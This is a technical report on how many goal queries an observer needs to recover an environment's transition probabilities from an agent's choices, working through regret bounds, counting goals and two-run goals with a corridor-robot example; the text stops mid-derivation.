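# How many questions it takes to recover an environment's dynamics from an agent's noisy choices

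## What is being recovered, and what counts as a query

An agent that does well at many different tasks has to choose its actions in line with how its environment responds to them. Its choices therefore carry information about the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action in each situation leads to each outcome. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer who sets such an agent a series of goals, and looks only at its first move each time, can work out those probabilities to within a stated error. (The proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning list the work as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*.) The theorem bears on Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent agent can do without a model of the world, because the world is its own best model. It also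 raises the question of how many goals the observer must set, and how often the observer must repeat each one if the agent randomizes or makes mistakes.

A robot in a corridor with five positions has two buttons, left and right. Pressing right from the middle moves it one place to the right 35% of the time; otherwise it stays where it is. The observer does not know this probability and never sees the robot move, but can offer it a choice of two tasks. In the first, the robot opens by pressing left, then must move at most ten times in 20 presses of right from the middle. In the second, it opens by pressing right, then must move more than ten times in the 20 presses. The robot cannot control how many of the 20 presses move it, so it does best by choosing the task more likely to succeed. A count of at most ten has probability 0.947 (calculated here), so a competent robot opens with left. If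 the observer lowers the dividing line from ten to three, a count above three has probability 0.956, and the robot opens with right. If the robot never errs, these two opening moves confine the unknown probability to between roughly 0.18 and 0.52 (calculated here).

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize. The corridor comes from this paper, and the 35% and the 20 attempts come from one of its diagrams.

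### Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the remaining direction

Planning computes a policy, the rule by which an agent acts, from known dynamics and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the dynamics, usually in the form of a reward function, a numerical score that the agent tries to make large. Richens and colleagues point out that this leaves a third problem, recovering the dynamics from the policy and the goal, which their theorem addresses.

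Inverse reinforcement learning methods generally assume that the environment is known, either as an explicit transition function or through recorded trajectories, according to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) relaxed this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimating both rewards and dynamics from demonstrations. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) is closer to the present problem. It uses tasks with known rewards to fit a model of the dynamics a human user believes in, which may differ from the real dynamics.

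*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that behaviour cannot determine both the goal and the model without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two. A robot that keeps pressing left may be trying to reach the left end with working buttons, or the right end with crossed wires. The observer in the corridor avoids this problem by setting the goals.

A single goal is still not enough in general. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with one exit and no randomness. The best attainable value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. Even a complete table of values for every square and move shows only whether a move brings the agent closer, so it cannot show which of two equally distant squares the move leads to. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its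 Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward holds |S| log |A| bits of information about an initially unknown environment, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For the corridor that is five bits (calculated here), which is too few to determine a table of 50 probabilities.

### The environment

The object to recover is a *controlled Markov process*. It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and for every state s, action a and possible next state s′ a transition probability

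p = P(s′ | s, a).

The next state depends only on the current state and action. The process includes no reward. In the corridor, |S| = 5 and |A| = 2, so the full table has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 entries. Most are zero because a press either moves the robot to one particular position or leaves it in place, but the observer does not know that in advance.

Richens and colleagues add some standard assumptions. The process is *communicating*, meaning that from every state, some finite sequence of actions leads to every other state with positive probability. In the corridor, four presses of "right" take the robot from the left end to the right end only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴, calculated here), but it can keep pressing, and with unlimited time it arrives with probability 1. This matters because a task with 20 attempts sends the robot back to the middle repeatedly. A trapdoor in the corridor could end the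 series early, and then the chance of completing a task would depend on more than the one probability under study. The goals have no deadline, so slow travel doesn't reduce the agent's chance of success.

The process is also *stationary*, meaning that p does not change over time. If the robot's motor wore out during the test, there would be no single value of p to find. There must be at least two actions, because the agent signals which task it has picked by its first action. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also requires that the choice of action affect the next state somewhere in the environment. In the basic setting, the agent sees the state it is in.

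### Goals, policies and regret

Goals are built from sub-goals, each of which specifies some states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent meets a sequence of sub-goals by meeting each in order, and meets an either-or goal by completing any one of its sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The robot's tasks begin with one sub-goal, the opening press. Each attempt adds two more: get to the middle and press right, and at the next step be (or not be) one place further along. The depth for n attempts is therefore 2n + 1, or 41 for the 20 attempts above.

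A *goal-conditioned policy* is a rule that takes a goal g and the history h so far and returns an action or, if the agent randomizes, a probability for each action:

π(a | h, g).

How good does the agent have to be? Richens and colleagues measure it by *regret*, written δ. The agent has worst-case regret δ on a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

P(agent achieves g) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability that any policy achieves g).

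In one of Cifuentes's examples, pressing "left" at the left end of the corridor, or "right" at the right end, returns the robot to the middle when the press works. The robot's goal is to reach either end and be back in the middle at the next step. Suppose "left" works 30% of the time and "right" 35%. A robot that always presses left achieves the goal with probability 0.30, while the best policy, always pressing right, achieves it with probability 0.35. The first robot's regret is 1 − 0.30/0.35, or about 0.14 (calculated here), which is within a bound of δ = 0.2 but above a bound of δ = 0.1.

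The shortfall is measured relative to the best policy's success rate, so if the best policy achieves a goal 1% of the time and the agent achieves it 0.8% of the time, the agent's regret on that goal is 0.2. The bound must hold for every goal, so a single goal on which the agent fails completely pushes δ to 1, however well it does on the others. Averaging the shortfall over the goals relaxes this requirement.

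Since regret compares the agent with the best policy in the real environment, the procedure recovers the real transition probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues show that if one instead assumes the agent is nearly optimal according to some internal model, right or wrong, the same procedure returns that model with the same error bound. Both versions of the theorem establish that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

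### Queries, samples and what they cost

In a *query*, the observer gives the agent one goal and looks at its first action, and need not wait for the agent to carry the goal out. This differs from ordinary statistics, where the observer would watch the robot press "right" many times and count how often it moved.

If the agent is deterministic, one query per goal is enough, since a second would show the same action. If the agent randomizes, the number of queries needed depends on the kind of access the observer has. Someone who can run the agent's program may be able to read off the action probabilities, and so learn from one query that the robot moves left first with probability 0.8. Nayebi works with this kind of access, using an estimator that adds up the probabilities of one branch over a series of goals. Someone outside the program sees only the action, left or right. Each such observation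 is a *sample*, an independent repetition of the query in which the agent is back in its starting state and has no memory of earlier rounds. An outside observer needs 64 samples to estimate that 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05 (calculated here).

The published theorems mostly assume that the observer can read the policy exactly. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments it takes if each returns one sampled action. The problem is posed for a related theorem, in which the observer alters the environment instead of the goal.

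Access to an agent's Q-values is richer still. Many agents compute these estimates of the long-run reward that each action will bring under a given goal. Letcher and colleagues showed that, when the Q-values are exact, every goal supplies a linear equation in the unknown transition probabilities, so |S| suitably varied goals determine them. In experiments on a small four-room maze, one goal was enough for near-perfect recovery when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. An action is much weaker evidence than a Q-value because it gives only an inequality: the branch the agent picked is not much less likely to succeed than the one it passed over.

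The cost of recovering a whole environment grows with the number of goals and with the number of samples per goal. If every transition probability takes K goals, and every goal m samples, the observer needs

K × m × |S|² × |A|

looks at a first action. Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, whose table has 2,000 entries. At ten goals per entry and 100 samples per goal, the total would be two million (calculated here).

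The observer stops looking after the first action, so a goal with 200 attempts takes no more looks than one with 20. But the longer goal requires a stronger guarantee from the agent, whose regret bound must hold at depth 401 instead of 41. Goals can also be too short. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent reveals nothing definite about any transition probability if its goals concern only the next state.

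### Binomial facts and three sources of error

Let X be the number of successes in n independent attempts, each of which succeeds with probability p. Then X has a binomial distribution:

P(X = r) = [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

Its mean is np and its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Its median is the whole number m for which "at most m" and "at least m" each have probability of at least one half. The median lies within 1 of the mean. For the robot, with p = 0.35 and n = 20, the mean is 7, the standard deviation is 2.13 and the median is 7 (calculated here).

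Dividing a count by n gives an estimate of p with a spread of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.107 for 20 attempts and 0.034 for 200. This is the typical error of someone who estimates p by watching the attempts and counting. But the median count divided by n is always within 1/n of p, or 0.05 for 20 attempts. An agent that always backs the more likely count switches sides at the median, so its choices can locate p more precisely than watching it make the same number of attempts would.

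That margin of about 1/n is the method's *limited resolution*. The dividing line between the two tasks is a whole number, so values of p that are too close together can produce identical choices, and only longer goals reduce this error.

*Suboptimality* matters when the two tasks are almost equally likely to succeed. With the dividing line at six, the robot succeeds with probability 0.417 if it bets on "at most six" and 0.583 if it bets on "more than six". The worse bet has a regret of 0.29 (calculated here). A deterministic robot with δ = 0.2 must therefore choose correctly, but one with δ = 0.3 may choose either bet, and the observer cannot tell a mistake from a genuine preference. Repeating the question does not help, but increasing the number of attempts n does, because the spread shrinks relative to n and fewer values of p leave the two tasks nearly even. For a deterministic agent with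 small δ, Richens and colleagues find an error with one term of order δ/√n and another of order 1/n, which remains when δ is zero.

*Sampling error* arises only when the agent randomizes and the observer sees its choices but not their probabilities. It falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. More samples can reveal at most the exact action probabilities, so any error from the agent's suboptimal policy remains.

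## A deterministic agent with bounded regret

The easiest agent to question never randomizes, and its worst-case regret never exceeds some known δ. For such an agent, Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues guarantees an estimate of each transition probability p with an error of at most

√(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))),

as long as the regret bound covers goals with n attempts. At n = 100 and δ = 0.5 the error is never more than 0.071 (calculated here), even though an agent with that regret may succeed only half as often as the best policy. The proof builds one family of goals, works out how a fairly competent agent must choose between their branches, and then applies a standard inequality.

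### The counting goal

The observer picks a transition to examine, from state s under action a to next state s′. The agent makes an attempt each time it takes a in s, and the attempt succeeds if the next state is s′. The observer also picks a number of attempts n and a threshold k. The agent can meet the resulting *counting goal* in two ways. It can open with one agreed action, make n attempts and see at most k successes, or it can open with a different action, make n attempts and see more than k. The robot in the corridor faced counting goals with n = 20, first with k = 10 and then with k = 3.

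The opening action only signals the branch, so any two different actions will do. Nayebi calls these marker actions and starts counting attempts at the next step, so the opening action does not affect the count. An agent that has bet on a low count cannot switch branches when the first few attempts succeed, because no history begins with both actions. Stopping early doesn't help either, because both branches require all n attempts.

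Formally, the goal is a list of every acceptable order of successes and failures. For 20 attempts, the two branches together contain 1,048,576 orders (this report's calculation), although shorter goals can serve a similar purpose.

### Why the success probabilities are binomial

Once the agent has picked a branch, it controls only how it returns to s after each attempt. To show that a clever route cannot improve its chances, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that returns the agent to s from anywhere in a single step. This cannot lower the best attainable success probability, because the agent can ignore the action. When the action is available, the agent only has to try the transition, return and try again, so any particular order of r successes and n − r failures has probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, which no policy in the real environment can exceed.

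Some policy in the real environment also matches it, because in a communicating environment the agent can always get back to s, however long it takes.

Two different orders cannot both happen, so their probabilities add. Exactly seven successes in 20 attempts can come about in 77,520 orders, for example, and with p = 0.35 these have a combined probability of 0.184 (calculated here). Adding up all the counts on each side of the dividing line gives

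best success probability for "at most k" = P(X ≤ k),

best success probability for "more than k" = P(X > k) = 1 − P(X ≤ k),

where X is the binomial number of successes in n attempts. Nothing about the environment matters any more except p. Cifuentes points out that the agent could even move at random after its opening action and still do as well as possible. The only skill these goals test is judging which side of the line the count is more likely to fall.

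### Where the choice flips

Raising k makes "at most k" easier to achieve and "more than k" harder. For the robot, with p = 0.35 and 20 attempts, "more than six" is still more likely than "at most six". When k is seven, "at most seven" has probability 0.601 and "more than seven" has 0.399 (calculated here). A robot that never errs therefore chooses right as its first action for every k up to six, and left from seven onwards.

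The *switch point*, k*, is the value of k at which the agent changes branches, so it picks "more than k* − 1" but "at most k*". For the perfect robot, k* = 7, the median of X. Dividing by the number of attempts gives 7/20 = 0.35, which happens to be exactly right. In general, the estimate is within 1/n of the true value.

### What the regret bound guarantees

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, and the regret bound limits how far off it can be. A deterministic agent commits itself to one branch, so its chance of achieving the goal is at most the best attainable chance for that branch. Suppose it picks "at most k". The regret bound then requires

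P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k).

Replacing P(X > k) with 1 − P(X ≤ k) and collecting terms gives

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

If the agent picks "more than k", the same algebra gives P(X > k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). At the switch point, the agent picked "at most k*" and, one step lower, "more than k* − 1". More than k* − 1 successes means at least k*, so

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

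When δ = 0, the threshold is one half, and the two conditions are the definition of the median. When δ = 0.5, the threshold is one third, so the switch point can be any count k for which the probability of k or fewer and the probability of k or more are each at least one third.

The *indifference band* is the set of values of k for which the regret bound allows either choice. With 100 attempts, p = 0.35 and δ = 0.5, the band runs from 33 to 36 (calculated here). At k = 36, "at most 36" has probability 0.627 and "more than 36" has 0.373, so choosing the worse branch gives up about 40% of the attainable success, which is within the 50% that δ = 0.5 allows. At k = 37, the worse branch would give up 58%, so the agent must pick "at most 37".

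### From the switch point to an error bound

The observer does not know p, so cannot calculate these binomial probabilities. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives a bound that holds for every p. The chance that any random variable lands t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same bound applies to landing that far below it.

Suppose k* lies t standard deviations above the mean np. The chance of at least k* successes is then at most 1/(1 + t²), but the regret bound has just shown it to be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Therefore

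1 + t² ≤ (2 − δ)/(1 − δ) = 1 + 1/(1 − δ),

and t is at most 1/√(1 − δ). If k* lies below the mean, the same argument applies to P(X ≤ k*). Since the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)),

|k* − np| ≤ √(np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)).

Taking k*/n as the estimate and dividing by n gives the error bound stated at the start.

Richens and colleagues publish the bound in terms of depth. With N for the depth, N = 2n + 1, so n = (N − 1)/2 and the bound becomes

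√(2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ))).

The paper uses n for depth, so its formula is easy to misread. With n = 100, the formula applies to goals with about 50 attempts. For p = 0.35 and δ = 0.5, it then gives 0.096, whereas 100 attempts give 0.067 (calculated here).

The exact binomial probabilities show how cautious the bound is. For p = 0.35 and n = 100, the possible switch points are as follows (all calculated here):

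| Regret δ | Threshold (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) | Possible switch points | Largest error of k*/n | Chebyshev bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 35 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.444 | 34 to 36 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 33 to 37 | 0.02 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 29 to 41 | 0.06 | 0.151 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 24 to 46 | 0.11 | 0.477 |

At δ = 0.5 the true error is at most 0.02, under a third of what the bound allows. The Chebyshev inequality holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, including very lopsided ones, and a binomial count is far from that worst case. An observer who has found a switch point of 35 and knows that δ = 0.5 can use the binomial probabilities to confine p to between about 0.32 and 0.38 (calculated here).

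The bound is still useful for planning, because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. To guarantee an error of at most ε before knowing anything about p, it is enough to have

n ≥ 1/(4ε²(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.5, reaching an error of 0.05 takes 200 attempts, and reaching 0.01 takes 5,000 (calculated here). The smaller error requires the strong assumption that the agent keeps its regret below 0.5 on goals of depth 10,001.

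### When the regret is small

The general bound is loose for good agents. Even at δ = 0 it allows an error of one standard deviation, though a perfect agent's switch point is known to be within 1/n. Richens and colleagues therefore derive a second estimate for small δ and large n, using the normal approximation to the binomial distribution.

For small δ the threshold (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is about 1/2 − δ/4, so the switch point can move away from the median only until it has given up a probability of δ/4. Near its centre, a normal distribution has a density of 1/√(2π) per standard deviation. A probability of δ/4 therefore corresponds to √(2π) × δ/4, or about 0.63δ, standard deviations. As a fraction of n this is

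δ × √(πp(1 − p)/(8n)),

which is of order δ/√n. A second term, of order 1/n, covers the rounding to whole numbers and the mismatch between the binomial and the normal distribution. For this version the estimate is (k* − 1/2)/n, since the true crossing lies somewhere between k* − 1 and k*. The error is then O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

With p = 0.35, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the term that depends on regret is 0.003 and the other term is 0.030 (calculated here from the published constants). The regret term becomes the larger one only after about 10,000 attempts. So for a fairly good agent, longer goals change the guarantee a lot, but modest reductions in regret hardly affect it.

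Can a different goal do better? Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, offer the agent a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is

P(X = r + 1)/P(X = r) = (n − r)p / ((r + 1)(1 − p)),

so a perfect agent is indifferent when p = (r + 1)/(n + 1), and its choices place p on a grid with steps of 1/(n + 1). For δ below 0.5 they prove an error of O(1/n) + O(δ). At n = 100 they put their bound at 0.67% and that of Theorem 1 at 5.31%.

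Which bound is tighter depends heavily on the regret δ and the number of attempts n. With p = 0.35, δ = 0.01 and n = 100, the two bounds are 0.007 and 0.048 (Theorem 1). With δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, they are 0.028 and 0.005 (Theorem 1). Both pairs were calculated for this report. In long goals, neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, so an agent with 10% regret can choose wrongly over a wide range of r, and adding attempts does not fix this.

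Much of the advantage at small n also comes from the Chebyshev inequality being conservative, and little of it from the goals. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the counting goal forces the switch point to be exactly 35. The exact-count goals allow estimates between 0.32 and 0.37 (calculated here). Lu and colleagues also aim to certify which transitions the agent handles well, rather than to find p. They begin by checking the agent's choices against the true p or a good outside estimate of it, which an observer trying to find p does not have.

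### Counting the queries

The published algorithm finds the switch point by linear search. The observer raises k one step at a time until the agent first picks "at most k". This takes up to n queries for each transition probability, because "more than n" is impossible and so the answer at k = n is known in advance. Richens and colleagues remark that a binary search would take far fewer queries.

In a *binary search* the observer halves the range each time. This may rely on consistent answers, but an imperfect agent can give either answer inside the indifference band. With 100 attempts, p = 0.35 and δ = 0.5, the robot might pick "at most 33", "more than 34", "at most 35" and "more than 36", so that its answers switch five times as the threshold rises instead of once.

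The search still works, for a reason this report derives from the proof. Cifuentes uses the fact that the agent's choices at the two ends are fixed. At k = −1 the branch "at most −1" is impossible, so any agent with δ below 1 must pick "more than". At k = n it must pick "at most". The observer keeps two values, a lower one where the agent picked "more than" and an upper one where it picked "at most", and asks about their midpoint. Whatever the agent answers, the midpoint replaces the value that had the same answer, and the gap halves. When the gap is down to 1, the observer has two neighbouring values between which the agent changes from "more than" to "at most".

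The derivation of the error bound used only the agent's choices at k* − 1 and k*. The bound therefore holds for any adjacent pair with the same flip, even if the agent flips several times or doesn't behave sensibly elsewhere.

For the robot with 100 attempts, the first two midpoints are 49 and 24, where it must pick "at most 49" and "more than 24". The next midpoint, 36, is inside the band, and the robot mistakenly picks "more than 36". It then has to pick "at most" at 42, 39 and 37, so the search ends with k* = 37 after six queries. The estimate is 0.37, and the mistake causes an error of 0.02 (calculated here).

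The gap starts at n + 1, so binary search takes about log₂(n + 1) queries, rounded up, which is five for 20 attempts, seven for 100 and 13 for 5,000. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. At 100 attempts, binary search takes at most 14,000 queries for all of them, and linear search takes at most 200,000.

In practice, linear search takes far fewer queries than its upper bound. From a given state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so their switch points add up to about n. Searching upwards from k = 0 takes k* + 1 queries for each next state, or about n + |S| in total. With 20 states and 100 attempts, this comes to about 120 queries per state and action, or about 12,000 for the whole environment, slightly fewer than binary search needs. For longer goals, binary search needs far fewer queries than linear search, with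 at most 26,000 at 5,000 attempts compared with about 500,000.

Combining them is better still. The observer first asks about k = 0 for every next state. If a transition never happens, "more than 0" is impossible, so the agent must pick "at most 0" and the search for that transition ends after one query. In the environment Richens and colleagues used for their experiments, each action has at most five possible outcomes, so the combined search takes at most 20 + 5 × 7 = 55 queries for each state and action, or 5,500 in all (totals calculated for this report).

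One advantage of asking about every k is that it can expose contradictions a binary search might miss. For example, an agent that picks "at most 20" out of 100 and also "more than 50" cannot have a regret as low as 0.5, because no value of p would keep the regret that low for both choices.

### Any regret below 1

The theorem holds for every δ below 1, even for an agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as it could. When k is far from np, one branch is almost certain to fail, and even a poor agent has to avoid it. The threshold (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is above zero, so the switch point is within a fixed number of standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation of the count grows only as √n, so as a fraction of n it shrinks towards zero.

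The method needs longer goals when regret is high. By the Chebyshev bound, goals must be 100 times as long for an agent with δ = 0.99 as for a perfect agent to give the same guarantee. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent with δ below 1 on long enough goals must have learned a highly accurate model of its environment.

That conclusion depends on the goals being long enough. Lu and colleagues prove that if a deterministic agent falls short of optimal and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state, then for any δ below 1, some sufficiently deep goal breaks the regret bound. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that achieves a task 95% as often as possible, and has to repeat it 14 times, achieves the whole series only 49% as often as possible (calculated here). This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which requires a regret bound only up to a fixed depth. But an observer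 cannot make the error as small as desired for a real, imperfect agent just by setting longer goals, because the agent's δ will rise as the goals lengthen.

### Rare transitions

The error bound limits the absolute error, which can be a poor guide for rare events. Suppose that pressing right in the middle of the corridor throws the robot back one place with probability 0.001. The chance that this never happens in 100 presses is 0.905, so the robot picks "at most 0" at the first query. The resulting estimate is 0, which is off by only 0.001 but wrongly implies that the robot is never thrown back.

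With 100 attempts, a perfect agent gives the same answers for every p below about 0.007, and an agent with δ = 0.5 may do so for every p up to about 0.011. A perfect agent's answers can distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0 only if the goals allow at least 693 attempts, because with fewer attempts the event is more likely never to occur than to occur at least once (all figures calculated here).

Dividing the error bound by p gives a bound on the relative error, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Richens and colleagues infer that for any finite depth there can be transitions so unlikely that the agent does not need to learn them. The procedure recovers probabilities of 0 and 1 exactly, because an agent with δ below 1 never chooses a branch that cannot succeed. The difficulty is with probabilities just above 0 or just below 1. If a rare outcome is dangerous, the recovered table can satisfy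 the theorem's error bound and still leave that outcome out.

### Goals that end at the next step

Richens and colleagues call goals that concern only the next state *myopic*. They state in Theorem 2 that if an agent is optimal on every myopic goal, the best possible bound on the error is 1, the same as for a blind guess.

The proof first reduces each myopic goal to a set of acceptable next states. This works because being in one set of states or another at the next step is the same as being in their union. For each pair of a starting state and a set, the optimal agent takes an action that gives the best chance of landing in the set, so its policy is a table with one action for each such pair.

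If every action in an environment has the same effect, so that left and right move the robot with the same probabilities, then every action is equally good for every goal. Any table of favourite actions is therefore optimal, whatever those probabilities are. An observer who has the table cannot rule out such an environment, or any value between 0 and 1 for any of its transition probabilities.

The proof relies on ties, since the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another in the environment it constructs. But the same problem arises without ties. Suppose the robot's goal is to be one place to the right at the next step. It presses right because left would never take it there, and it would do so whether right worked 1% or 99% of the time. With a myopic goal, the agent compares how likely different actions are to produce the same outcome, so its choices reveal at most the order of those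 probabilities.

The counting goal works because both branches involve the same action in the same state. The agent has to judge whether a single transition is more likely to succeed often or fail often, and its choice places p above or below a particular number. Its opening move must be separate from the move being tested, so the goal needs more than one step, but one attempt can be enough. With n = 1 and k = 0, a goal of depth 3, a perfect agent picks "more than 0" if p is above one half and "at most 0" if p is below (worked out here).

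### Do the goals ask for the answer?

One objection to the counting goal is that choosing between "at most ten of 20" and "more than ten of 20" is very close to answering whether p is above one half. If the theorem assumes that the agent does well on questions about p, it is hardly surprising that p can be recovered from the agent's answers. The theorem would not apply to an agent that could cook, drive and write letters but had never thought about how often a button works in 20 presses.

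Richens and colleagues state the theorem for an agent with bounded regret on all goals up to a given depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses very few of them. For each transition, it needs the regret bound on only n counting goals, all simple either-or tasks. They expect that many other small sets of goals would work equally well, perhaps including quite different kinds of tasks. On their reading, an agent that learns a few simple tasks of the right sort learns enough about its environment to handle, in principle, any other task there.

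The derivation uses the regret bound only at k* − 1 and k*, so it needs just two goals per transition rather than n, although nobody knows in advance which two.

This reply answers the complaint that the theorem assumes too much competence. It is less convincing against the complaint that the goals are loaded, because every goal in the small set that suffices is about p. Nayebi concedes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Ordinary reward-seeking is a much weaker test. The formula in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* implies that an optimal policy for a single reward contains only five bits of information about the corridor.

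*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that these theorems treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and that the observer recovers the model by querying that mapping with different tasks. Each answer gives little information. For example, the robot's first press under one counting goal gives a single bit, and the observer infers p from how that press changes as k changes.

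As a claim about what every capable agent must know, the theorem is only as strong as the case that a capable agent can handle counting goals. The objection matters much less for an observer who wants to recover p, because the observer chooses the goals and has good reason to choose ones that bear directly on p. The theorem shows that the agent need not be able to state p or answer questions about it. It only has to act with regret below 1, and about log₂(n + 1) first moves are enough to recover p.

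## Shorter goals: a run of successes against a run of failures

A counting goal with n attempts, written out in full, lists 2ⁿ orders of successes and failures. For n = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences of 201 sub-goals each (calculated here), too many for any observer to write down or any agent to read.

This is partly due to the notation. The goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens now, next or eventually, which has no symbol for counting. According to *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015), adding such a symbol makes the language exponentially more concise without letting it express anything new. This matters because the size of a formula can strongly affect how long it takes to check, as *Counting CTL* (2012) notes for a related logic.

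An agent that understands "at most 35 of 100" avoids the exponentially long list, but not every agent that reads temporal logic would. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) converts each goal into an automaton, a diagram of the stages of the task, and then lists the routes through it that achieve the goal. In a counting goal, every order of successes and failures is a separate route, so the list would again be exponentially long.

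### Two sequences are enough

In a *two-run goal* the agent has only two ways to succeed. It can open with one action and then succeed on each of its first r attempts, or open with another action and then fail on each of its first s attempts. The attempts are independent, so the best success probabilities are

pʳ for the run of successes,

(1 − p)ˢ for the run of failures.

With r = 41 and s = 100, the goal consists of one sequence of 83 sub-goals and one of 201. It is as deep as a counting goal with 100 attempts, but its length grows in proportion to n instead of doubling with each extra attempt.

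Richens and colleagues give a procedure based on these goals as a simpler alternative to their main algorithm, but describe its error bounds as weaker. Cifuentes proves a bound for this procedure that shrinks faster than their general bound. Cifuentes also notes that the procedure requires the agent to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, and that the number of such goals grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially.

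### From the switch to p

The observer first asks about one success against one failure. A perfect agent picks the likelier outcome, which shows whether p is above or below one half. Suppose p is below; otherwise successes and failures swap roles. The observer then fixes the run of failures at s = n and varies r. The agent picks the run of successes when pʳ ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ. Taking logarithms gives

r log p ≥ n log(1 − p),

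and dividing by n log p, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

r/n ≤ log(1 − p)/log p.

The ratio on the right, which we call α, rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to one half. If the agent picks successes at one value of r and failures at the next, α lies between two neighbouring multiples of 1/n.

For the robot, with p = 0.35 and n = 100, α is 0.4103, so the switch falls between r = 41 and r = 42. That places α between 0.41 and 0.42. No simple formula gives p from α, but solving the equation numerically puts p between 0.3499 and 0.3537. One switch therefore determines p to within about 0.004 (calculated here). Richens and colleagues use the halfway point, r = 41.5, and solve p⁴¹·⁵ = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which gives an estimate of 0.352.

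With counting goals of 100 attempts, a perfect agent's choices would narrow p to between about 0.346 and 0.355, a range of 0.010. The two-run goal gives a narrower range here because, near p = 0.35, a change of 0.01 in α changes p by only 0.0039. For rarer transitions, p changes faster with α. At p = 0.1 the same change in α changes p by 0.015, and the two-run goal is less precise than the counting goal for every p below about 0.16 (all figures calculated here).

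This conversion is where the logarithm in Cifuentes's result comes from. The rate at which p changes with α grows roughly like |log p| as p becomes small. Cifuentes handles the smallest values separately, which leaves p at or above 1/(n + 1), and obtains an error of at most

2 log(n + 1)/n.

For any fixed p, the error still shrinks like 1/n. The extra factor of log n comes from requiring a single bound to hold for every p.

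At n = 100 the bound is 0.092, over 20 times the range left for the robot. It is also larger than the 0.05 that the Chebyshev bound guarantees for a perfect agent, and falls below the Chebyshev bound only after about 680 attempts (calculated here). Cifuentes calls the result a clear improvement over Theorem 1, which is true if the comparison is with the general bound for long goals. But a perfect agent's answers to counting goals already locate p to within 1/n, with no logarithm, so for such an agent the gain is that the goals are shorter.

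The observer could also vary s. Fractions r/s with s up to 100 lie much closer together than hundredths, and the nearest ones on either side of α, 16/39 and 39/95, would confine p to a range of about 0.0001 without making the goals deeper. However, telling α apart from 16/39 requires a nearly perfect agent, with a regret below 0.4% (calculated here).

### When successes are very rare

The smallest useful value of r is 1. If the agent prefers n failures in a row to a single success, then

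p ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ⁿᵖ.

With x = np, this becomes xeˣ ≤ n. The largest x that satisfies it is the Lambert function W(n), which grows slightly more slowly than log n. The observer estimates p as 0, so the error is at most W(n)/n. If the agent prefers the single success, then p ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 1 − np, so p is at least 1/(n + 1) and the conversion from α applies.

With 100 attempts, a perfect agent gives the same answers for every p below 0.033 under two-run goals, compared with 0.007 under counting goals. Telling p = 0.001 from p = 0 takes 6,905 attempts with two-run goals and 693 with counting goals (calculated here). A counting goal can have the agent choose between "never in n attempts" and "at least once in n attempts". A two-run goal requires the success to come on the first attempt, which is much less likely, so the run of failures has to be much longer before the agent stops choosing it.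 Counting goals are therefore better for an observer worried about rare and dangerous outcomes, if the agent can read them.

### What regret changes

Suppose the agent is deterministic and has regret δ. If it picks the run of successes, the regret bound requires

pʳ ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The same algebra as before then gives

r/n ≤ α + |log(1 − δ)|/(n |log p|).

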